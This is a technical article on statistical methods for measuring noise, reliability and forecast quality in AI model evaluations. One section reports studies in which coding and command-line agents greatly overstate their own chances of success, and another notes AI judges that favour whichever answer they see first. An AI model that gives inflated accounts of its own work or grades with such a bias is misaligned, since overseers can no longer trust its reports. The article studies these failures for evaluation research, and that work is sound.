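There is no ready-made forecast of whether a model will pass a test item. The evaluator has to construct one from the model's pass rate over repeated runs, the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text, the confidence it states, or the output of a separate predictor.

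| Forecast | What the probability describes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate over runs | Another run of the item with the same settings | Effects of other settings |
| Token probabilities | The next piece of text, given the text so far | Whether a long piece of work succeeds |
| Stated confidence | Whatever the prompt asked the model to estimate | Any guaranteed link to real frequencies |
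| Separate predictor | Results on items with similar features | Differences between items that look alike |

Token probabilities work well in one narrow case, when a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter at a temperature of 1. The probability of the right letter is then the pass rate, so the evaluator can read it from one run instead of estimating it from hundreds.

Token probabilities don't give a well-defined forecast when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose its reasoning leads it to put 99 percent on the right letter in half of its runs and 1 percent in the other half. In every run the final letter looks almost certain, with a Brier entropy of 0.01. But the pass rate across runs is 50 percent, with an entropy of 0.25, and only repeated runs reveal it. For a coding agent, multiplying all the token probabilities gives the chance of writing that exact text.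 That chance is tiny whether or not the code works, since many other texts would also solve the problem.

### Confidence without much information

Stated confidence is the easiest forecast to get, but so far it has been a poor one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run the tests. The table shows its average estimate after seeing the finished work, and the AUC of its estimates before and after the attempt. An AUC of 0.5 means the estimates separate successes from failures no better than guessing.

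| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three did slightly better before they saw the finished work, but with only 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. Faulty tests may explain part of the overconfidence. In OpenAI's audit, roughly a quarter of SWE-Bench Pro tasks had faults that could make good work fail. Even if every such fault had turned a success into a failure, gaps of about 13, 30 and 9 points would remain.

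Other studies found the same pattern on other tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the average estimate was 15 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 41 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked models for their confidence during long tasks. Average confidence was 77 percent halfway through and 65 percent at the end, but only 31 percent of attempts succeeded.

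*Last Step Matters* also reports the expected calibration error, which groups forecasts with similar confidence and averages the gaps between each group's confidence and its success rate. The error was 0.46 halfway and 0.34 at the end. Both figures match the gap between overall average confidence and the overall success rate, which can happen only if no group was underconfident.

The RSS is sensitive to unjustified variation in confidence but not to an unjustified average, so it could miss this overconfidence entirely. If an agent stated 73 percent on every task and succeeded on 35 percent, the ratio would be 1, as it is whenever forecasts don't vary. If the agent instead stated 99 percent on half the tasks and 47 percent on the rest, with no relation to success, the average would still be 73 percent but the RSS would fall to 0.66.

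Recalibration can make forecasts right on average. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard two-parameter correction lowered the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to 0.01. But with an AUC of 0.58, the corrected forecasts can't separate successes from failures much better than the base rate does.

Telling the second agent to look for bugs also reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this instruction lowered the estimates by about the same amount on successes and failures, so it added no information. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes, which would be an improvement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

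### Predicting results from the items themselves

A separate predictor can estimate a model's chance of success without using the model's own forecast. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. They also rated how hard each answer was to guess. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate the probability of success on an item from its ratings.

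| Items to predict | AUC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These forecasts are far more informative than the coding agents' stated confidence, though the items were mostly short-answer questions and the models were older. Using a model's average score as the forecast for every item gives an AUC of 0.5, because identical forecasts cannot rank the items.

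The predictor's entropy is not the model's run-to-run noise, however. If the predictor is calibrated, then under the Brier score

predictor's average entropy = mean of p(1 − p) + average variance of p among items with the same forecast.

Suppose a predictor forecasts 50 percent for a group of items, and the model passes half of them 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The predictor's entropy is 0.25, of which only 0.09 is noise between runs. The other 0.16 comes from differences between items that the ratings do not capture, and better ratings could remove it. Zhou and colleagues list guessing, changes in wording, random sampling and imperfect grading among the other limits on prediction.

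This split also gives prediction contests a score to aim for. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* took entries at Stanford from September to November 2026. Contestants wrote programs that predicted whether an AI system had passed an item that was not in the training data. The organisers used the Brier score and treated every recorded run as a separate outcome to predict. A program that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Even a program that predicted each item's exact pass rate, p, would on average score the mean of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the suite with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1. On that suite, a score of 0.15 would be only 0.06 above the lowest expected score. Organisers who have several runs per item could estimate this minimum and publish it beside the leaderboard.

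### A single answer

A system that always gives the same answer produces forecasts of 0 and 1. These forecasts have zero entropy, so the RSS is zero whenever the outcomes have any uncertainty, no matter how good the forecasts are.

The denominator of the ratio is still usable. Suppose a deterministic system passes half of a suite's items, and in real use it succeeds on 90 percent of tasks like the ones it passed and 20 percent of tasks like the ones it failed. The recalibrated forecasts are 0.9 and 0.2, and their self-skill score is 0.51. The test therefore removes about half of the uncertainty about real use, which is more useful to know than an RSS of zero.

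For numerical results, an evaluator can report the average absolute error, which equals the average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) when each forecast is a single number.

### Answers in free text

Bröcker and Bach define their ratio for outcomes that are either a category from a finite set or a list of numbers. An essay or open-ended reply is neither, so the evaluator has to convert it to one of these first.

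One conversion is an embedding, the list of numbers representing a text's meaning that Hägele and colleagues used to measure scatter. The energy score extends the CRPS to such lists. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome,

energy score = average distance from X to y − ½ × average distance from X to X′.

The embedding score's entropy is half the average distance between two draws. The score is proper, so the mathematics of the RSS carries over. But wording affects the distances, which is also a problem when measuring scatter. Suppose two refusals of a dangerous request are typically 0.4 apart, as are two replies that comply, while a refusal and a compliant reply are 0.5 apart. A model that always refuses has an entropy of 0.20, and a model that complies half the time has an entropy only slightly higher, at 0.225. The Brier entropy of "did it comply?", by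 contrast, rises from zero to its maximum of 0.25.

Recalibration is also difficult, because an embedding may have hundreds of dimensions and a suite only a few hundred items. Embeddings are probably more useful for finding groups of similar replies than for scoring them. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over the meanings of replies instead of their wordings. To use it in the RSS, an evaluator would have to fix the categories before collecting the outcomes and include one for replies that fit none of the others. For most free-text evaluations, a short list of categories such as "refused", "complied" and "unclear", scored with the Brier rule, is the safer choice.

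### Agents that remember earlier runs

Repeated runs don't estimate a single pass rate if one run can affect the next. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of solving a task. If it succeeds, it saves the solution to a notes file and passes every later run. If it fails, its chance on the next run is still 50 percent.

The chance of passing rises from 50 percent on the first run to 75, 87.5, 94 and 97 percent over the next four. The average over the five runs is 81 percent, which is too high for a user who starts with an empty notes file and too low for a sixth run, where the chance is 98 percent. Shared state can also lower the chance of passing, for example when a failed run leaves a database broken for the next.

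The evaluator can restore a saved copy of the whole environment before every run if users will also start fresh. If memory is part of the product, a run should be the complete sequence of tasks. The evaluator then repeats the sequence from the beginning and forecasts the result of the fifth task, for example, from the fifth task's results in other sequences. Each sequence is one cluster for the bootstrap, so ten sequences of 50 tasks provide ten independent histories, not 500.

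### Best-of-n scores

For a best-of-n score such as pass@5, the forecast has to describe the best of the n attempts. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, the best result is a pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If an item passes two of ten runs, this formula with p = 0.2 and n = 5 gives 67 percent. An unbiased estimate is the share of all sets of five runs that contain at least one pass, which is 196 of 252, or 78 percent.

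The Brier entropy of the best-of-n result, which measures its noise, is (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)²ⁿ. Estimating it without bias takes more runs, at least 2n per item, because the evaluator must compare two separate sets of n runs. Ten runs per item are enough for best of five, but for best of ten they give only one result, which is too few to estimate the noise without bias.

These formulas also assume that someone can recognise the successful attempt. With a 20 percent pass rate and five attempts, at least one works 67 percent of the time, but a user who picks one at random gets a working solution 20 percent of the time. If an automatic selector picks the attempt, each run should include all five attempts and the selection.

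### Graders that change their minds

A grader's random errors can create noise even when the model has none. Suppose a model always solves half the items and never solves the rest, and an AI judge reverses 10 percent of its verdicts at random. The recorded pass rates are 0.9 and 0.1 and the noise share is 0.36, the same as in the running example. More runs with one verdict each would not show that the judge is responsible, no matter how many there were.

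Grading each answer twice separates the two sources. Half the disagreement rate between two verdicts on the same answer estimates the grader's contribution to the entropy. Here the verdicts disagree 18 percent of the time, so the estimate is 0.09, which is all of the item entropy. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts would raise the recorded pass rate on the solved items from 90 to 97 percent. It would not help if the grader makes the same mistake every time, because a consistent mistake adds no noise.

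### A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs

Rare events are the hardest case for safety evaluations. If a model fails dangerously in one of every 1,000 runs of a prompt, ten runs will include no failures 99 percent of the time. The forecast probability of failure is then zero, and if the model fails in the run used to score the forecast, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

Bröcker and Bach avoided infinite penalties by replacing forecasts of 0 with 0.01. This was a small change with 25 ensemble members, because the lowest possible forecast above zero was 0.04. When failures are rare, the same floor can determine the result. Even with 1,000 runs per prompt, it would replace every observed rate from 0.001 to 0.009 with 0.01.

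In this example, ten of 1,000 prompts have a true failure rate of 50 percent, and the other 990 have a rate of 0.1 percent. To isolate the effect of the floor, we assume the forecast runs show a failure rate of exactly 50 percent on the ten risky prompts and no failures on the rest. In practice, with ten runs per prompt, about ten of the 990 would show a failure. The recalibrated forecasts equal the true rates in every row.

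| Value used in place of zero | RSS, logarithmic | RSS, Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.43 |
| 0.001 (the true rate) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0.000001 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Zero left unchanged | Log-odds fit fails | 0.86 |

Every row uses the same data, so under the logarithmic score the choice of floor alone determines whether the runs seem to overstate the noise by a factor of two or understate it by almost as much. Adding half a pass and half a failure, the earlier remedy, doesn't help either, because it turns zero failures in ten runs into a forecast of 4.5 percent, which is 45 times the true rate.

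The Brier score needs no floor on forecast probabilities, which makes it the better default, but it barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. Forecasting zero when the true rate is one in 1,000 raises the expected score by only one millionth. The Brier and logarithmic scores can also disagree about which forecaster is better. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) cites a study in which rankings by the two scores had a correlation of only 0.15. It recommends choosing the rule to fit the decision, and forecasters should know in advance which rule will be used.

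A better design is to forecast a less rare event, such as whether a batch of 1,000 runs contains any failures. If runs fail at a rate of one in 1,000, a batch contains at least one failure 63 percent of the time, and both scoring rules work well at that probability. The evaluator can also use the CRPS to score forecasts of the number of failures in each batch. Ten batches take 10,000 runs, so this design suits a few important prompts better than a whole suite.

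If 10,000 runs are spread evenly over 1,000 prompts and no run fails, the average failure rate across the suite is below about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. But each prompt has had only ten runs, and ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. Lowering the limit for one prompt to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs. If the budget doesn't allow that, the evaluator should publish the number of failures, the number of runs and the upper limit on the failure rate, and leave out the RSS.

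## What do other measures of signal and noise add?

The ratio of skill scores (RSS) compares a forecast with an outcome. AI developers often need more basic evidence that a benchmark can distinguish good training data from bad before they pay to train a large model. In *Signal and Noise*, David Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI proposed a signal-to-noise ratio for this purpose.

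### A ratio for choosing training data

A developer with two candidate datasets can train a small model on each, see which scores higher, and use the winning dataset for the large model. Heineman and colleagues call the share of such choices that turn out right "decision accuracy". They measured it with 25 sets of training data, using models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with about 1 billion. For each benchmark they calculated

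signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of scores / mean score.

The signal comes from the final scores of different models of the same size. The noise comes from the last few checkpoints of each training run, averaged over the models. Measuring this checkpoint noise requires no extra training. To see whether it could stand in for other kinds of noise, the team trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of their training data. Checkpoint noise correlated strongly with both kinds across benchmarks (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

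The study covers 30 benchmarks. On a standard group of them, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal alone and noise alone had little correlation with it. The researchers then tried three ways to raise the ratio:

- **Dropping noisy subjects.** Using only 16 subjects from the general-knowledge test MMLU raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points.
- **Averaging checkpoints.** Averaging each model's last few scores raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9 to 71.3 percent.
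- **Changing the metric.** Replacing accuracy with bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90 percent of benchmarks.

A low signal-to-noise ratio may also point to bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5 percent of questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But chance alone would put about seven there, since MMLU has only 57 subjects.

Bits per byte is a form of the logarithmic score. It is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the correct answer's text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Small models that never solve a hard problem can still differ in how much probability they give the correct answer, so bits per byte measures differences that accuracy doesn't. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and how well 150-million-parameter models predicted the larger models' ranking.

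| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH, mathematics | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP, programming | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| SQuAD, reading | 23.8 | 29.0 | 60% | 62% |

SQuAD has the highest ratio under the usual scores but poor decision accuracy, so a high ratio is no guarantee.

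Since this ratio involves no forecast, it can't show whether repeated runs overstate or understate the uncertainty in a later result. It is closer to the noise share with models as cases, but its scale is harder to interpret. If 25 models were equally good and their noise were normally distributed, the gap between the best and worst scores would average 3.9 noise standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for five models. A ratio of 4 may therefore reflect only noise, and ratios based on different numbers of models are not comparable. GSM8K and Minerva MATH had ratios below 4 under their usual scores, and decisions based on them were about as good as coin flips.

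Wang objects to this way of measuring noise. All the checkpoints answer the same questions, so their spread leaves out the data noise from choosing those questions. The same is true of the spread between models trained with different random seeds, which Wang calls an intuitive standard but not the statistical one. If changing the seed had no more effect than chance, about 5 percent of pairs of seeds would differ significantly at the 5 percent level. Wang found more such pairs than that on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, so variation between seeds is too strict a standard there. Wang found fewer on HellaSwag, where it is too lenient.

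An error bar based only on the choice of questions can also mislead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained the same model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured, and larger than the ±3.4-point error bar they give for the choice of 1,000 questions. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, but they show that a single run per method was misleading.

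Researchers can ignore training seeds when comparing two finished models, but not when comparing two training methods, because running the same method again would produce a different model.

### Dividing the variance among its causes

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates several sources of variation together. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains in its textbook, the items, raters and occasions in an evaluation are samples from a larger set that the evaluator could equally have used. The theory estimates how consistent a score would be across that set.

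When several models answer the same items and several raters grade them, the variance in scores has seven parts: one each for models, items and raters, one for the interaction between each pair of these, and a residual. Testing on different dates adds occasion as another source of variance.

A pilot study, called a G-study, estimates these parts. A D-study then uses them to plan the full evaluation. With n items and k raters, the reliability of a ranking of models is

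G = M / (M + MI/n + MR/k + E/(nk)),

where M is the variance between models, MI is the interaction between models and items, MR is the interaction between models and raters, and E is the remainder.

Suppose M is 0.01, MI is 0.05, MR is 0.002 and E is 0.10. With 100 items and one rater, G is 0.74. Doubling the items raises G to 0.78, while adding a second rater instead raises it to 0.83. Both options require 200 gradings per model, but doubling the items also means writing 100 new ones, so adding a second rater is the better choice here.

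The formula leaves out overall differences between items and between raters because they affect every model equally. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of how appropriately people use a second language, includes them only in what it calls absolute error. A judge who takes five points off every model doesn't change the ranking, but could make a model fail a fixed safety threshold.

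For a fixed number of attempts, using as many items as possible gives the most precise average score. If B is the variance between items, W is the variance between runs on the same item, and each of n items gets T runs, the variance of the average score is B/n + W/(nT). When the number of attempts, nT, is fixed, the second term is constant, and adding items reduces the first. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives an example with 400 attempts in which B is about five times W. Using 100 items with four runs each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than using ten items with 40 runs each. By the same formula, using 400 items with one run each would nearly halve the standard error of the 100-item design, but the evaluator could no longer measure the noise between runs.

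*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much the best plan depends on the suite. Messing used three AI judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including their disagreements over particular items and prompts, made up 73 percent of the variance of the average score, while run-to-run noise made up less than 0.5 percent. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running every combination eight times cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost of the original setup. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, about 80 percent of the variance came from the questions.

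Error bars based on reruns alone can be far too narrow. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0 reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and agent software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Reliability can be low because the systems being compared score almost the same, even if the runs aren't noisy. Wiedmann and colleagues found that their astronomy question task would need far more runs than their other tasks to compare genuine attempts reliably. Nearly all of those attempts used the same weaker specialist model, so the agent configurations barely differed in score.

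### A steady score can be uninformative

A single reliability figure for a group of models can hide a suite's failure to separate some of them. Item response theory addresses this by giving each model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The chance that the model passes the item is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty is the ability at which a model passes half the time. The discrimination sets how sharply the pass rate rises around that point.

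The information an item gives about a model's ability is a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the model's chance of passing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this information is highest when the model has an even chance of passing, and that doubling the discrimination at that point quadruples it. The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the items' total information.

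If an item's discrimination is 1, its information is p(1 − p), which is also its Brier entropy, so the same quantity counts as noise in the noise share and as information here. An item that a model passes half the time has the least predictable result, but its pass rate also responds most to a small change in ability. An item that the model always passes gives the same result every time, so it can't distinguish that model from a better one.

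A suite therefore measures ability well only over a limited range. Its designers can give all the items a similar difficulty, which makes it precise over a narrow range, or spread the difficulties out to cover a wider range less precisely. The table compares two invented suites of 100 items, all with a discrimination of 1. One has every item at difficulty 0, and the other spreads its items evenly from −4 to 4.

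| Model's ability | Pass rate, single difficulty | Standard deviation of that score | Standard error of ability, single difficulty | Standard error of ability, spread difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.1 points | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.8 points | 1.23 | 0.55 |

On the single-difficulty suite, the strongest model's score varies least between runs, but its ability is the least certain. It would pass all 100 items in about half of its runs, and a perfect score puts no upper limit on how able it might be, a problem called saturation. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a saturated suite's overall reliability may still look high, because the suite can separate weaker models well even when it fails to separate the newest ones. Similarly, a suite that is too hard for weak models can separate strong models but not weak ones.

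*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses a version of the curve with a third parameter, which can represent the success rate from guessing. A model that guesses at random on a four-option item has a Brier entropy of about 0.19 on that item, but the result provides almost no information about its ability.

Evaluators can try to choose items that suit each model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that HellaSwag items are most informative when their difficulty is close to the model's current ability. But these difficulties are estimates, and in *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), treating them as exact made the information from many items fall almost to zero, especially for the weakest and strongest models. Allowing for uncertainty in the difficulties largely avoided this. It could also change which items looked best, and for models at the 75th percentile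 of the ability range, the two methods' item rankings had a correlation of −0.40. Wang adds that when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run, a small number of questions can't give a reliable signal, however carefully evaluators choose them.

### General ability and benchmark-specific skill

Even a precise score may reflect something broader than the benchmark's name suggests. In a study for ICML 2026, Hardy and colleagues compared six ways of explaining results on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They preferred a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general ability, a separate ability specific to that benchmark, and noise.

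General ability rose strongly with model size. Ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, rose too, but ability specific to the reasoning tests BBH and GPQA hardly changed. A larger model's higher score on BBH is therefore mostly evidence of general ability. The noise share would count both general and test-specific ability as signal, because both make results on particular items more predictable.

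The researchers also used generalizability theory to divide the variance in leaderboard scores by source. The choice of benchmark accounted for 43 percent, the contributor who submitted the model for 9 percent and the model's architecture for 4 percent. The contributor effect probably reflects unrecorded differences in data and training, which someone comparing architectures would want to remove but someone studying training methods would want to measure.

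When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by estimated general ability instead of leaderboard score, about 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1 percent stayed in that group. They conclude that the highest positions are very sensitive to noise. That is plausible, but their estimates also depend on a model's size, type and contributor, so they may be too low for a model that is unusually good for its size.

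### The measures side by side

| Measure | Question it answers | Data it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise share | How uncertain is a result once the item is known? | At least two runs per item | Changes in conditions between runs and later use |
| RSS | Do repeated runs overstate or understate the uncertainty in a chosen outcome? | Repeated runs and a separate outcome for each item | How much signal there is |
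| Heineman's signal-to-noise ratio | Is a ranking of small models likely to hold for large ones? | Several models and their late checkpoints | Chance in the choice of questions |
| Generalizability coefficient | Would the ranking hold with other items, raters or dates? | A pilot that varies each of these | Anything the pilot kept fixed |
| Item information | Which models can the suite tell apart? | Many models' answers to the same items | Whether the items test the intended ability |
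| Factor model | How much of a score reflects general ability? | Item results from many models on several benchmarks | Run-to-run noise, if each model ran only once |

### Does the ratio of skill scores earn its place?

Under the Brier score, the noise share is one minus the intraclass correlation. Standard software can compute this correlation, and there are standard formulas for its error. If the outcome is another run under the same conditions, the true RSS is 1, so estimating it adds no information. If the conditions differ between runs, a G-study can include the prompt or the date as a source of variation.

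The noise share also has the weakness seen earlier on GAIA, because it depends on how much the items differ as well as on how consistent the model is. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also improves. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, that rule would cast doubt on GPT-5's 14-point lead over GPT-4o, because GPT-5's intraclass correlation was 0.50 and GPT-4o's was 0.74. Much of that difference in correlation arises because GPT-5's results varied less between questions.

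The case for the RSS is that each of the older measures can miss part of a change. The next table returns to two earlier examples, both of which start with pass rates of 0.9 on half the items and 0.1 on the rest. The interaction is the share of variance that a G-study would attribute to items responding differently to the change.

| Change | Intraclass correlation, before and after | Interaction | RSS, Brier |
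|---|---|---|---|
| A new prompt moves the pass rates to 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 4% | 0.43 |
| One in eight items swaps pass rates between sessions | 0.64 and 0.64 | 8% | 0.56 |

Comparing the two intraclass correlations misses the swapped items, because the suite still has the same mix of easy and hard items. The G-study detects the swap but makes the new prompt look less important. A standard G-study also pools the run-to-run noise from both prompts, which hides the rise in average item entropy from 0.09 to 0.21. The RSS drops well below 1 in both cases but doesn't show which kind of change took place.

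An evaluator who reported the noise separately for each condition, along with the interaction, would detect both changes without the RSS. Under squared error, the RSS is a convenient summary of variances and covariances that other methods can also estimate. It is more useful when squared error is the wrong penalty, for example when rare failures matter and the logarithmic score suits the decision better, or when the outcome is one of several categories. It also keeps the forecast and the outcome separate, which fits a test meant to predict real use. But it requires an extra recalibration step, and researchers have barely studied the statistic's error properties.

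Stanford AIMS Lab suggests that added complexity in an analysis should change the conclusion, not merely be statistically significant. By that standard, the RSS is not worth calculating for ordinary reruns of one setup. It may be worth calculating when a team has outcomes from real use, but no published case appears to show it changing a decision based on simpler measures.

### Repeatable but wrong

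All of these measures can give good results for a suite that tests the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a partial check for memorised answers, based on item response theory. If a model with a predicted 5 percent chance of passing an item passes it, the squared error, divided by its expected size, is 19. The average over all models should be about 1, so a few such passes make the item stand out. But if every model has memorised the answer, the item looks easy and the check doesn't flag it.

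A suite can also cover too little. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test with no coded hate speech. In the study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, accuracy did not capture the main effect of training. Before training, the models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts. Afterwards they reasoned in the language of the question about 98 percent of the time, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Testing the same ability in different formats can expose some of these problems. If scores on multiple-choice reasoning questions correlate more with scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions than with scores on open-ended reasoning questions, the format probably affects the scores more than reasoning ability does.

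Biased graders are another source of repeatable error. Some AI judges favour whichever of two answers they see first. Several judges can share this bias, so agreement between them doesn't rule it out. Swapping the order of the answers reveals it.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer 90 percent of the time, and model A's answer comes first in half of the comparisons. In repeated runs, model A wins 90 percent of those comparisons and 10 percent of the rest. The noise share is 0.36, so the results appear to contain plenty of signal. Swapping the answers reverses the win rates, but the RSS is still exactly 1, as it was for the forecaster who got everything backwards. But the calibration error is 0.64, so the forecasts are much worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent.
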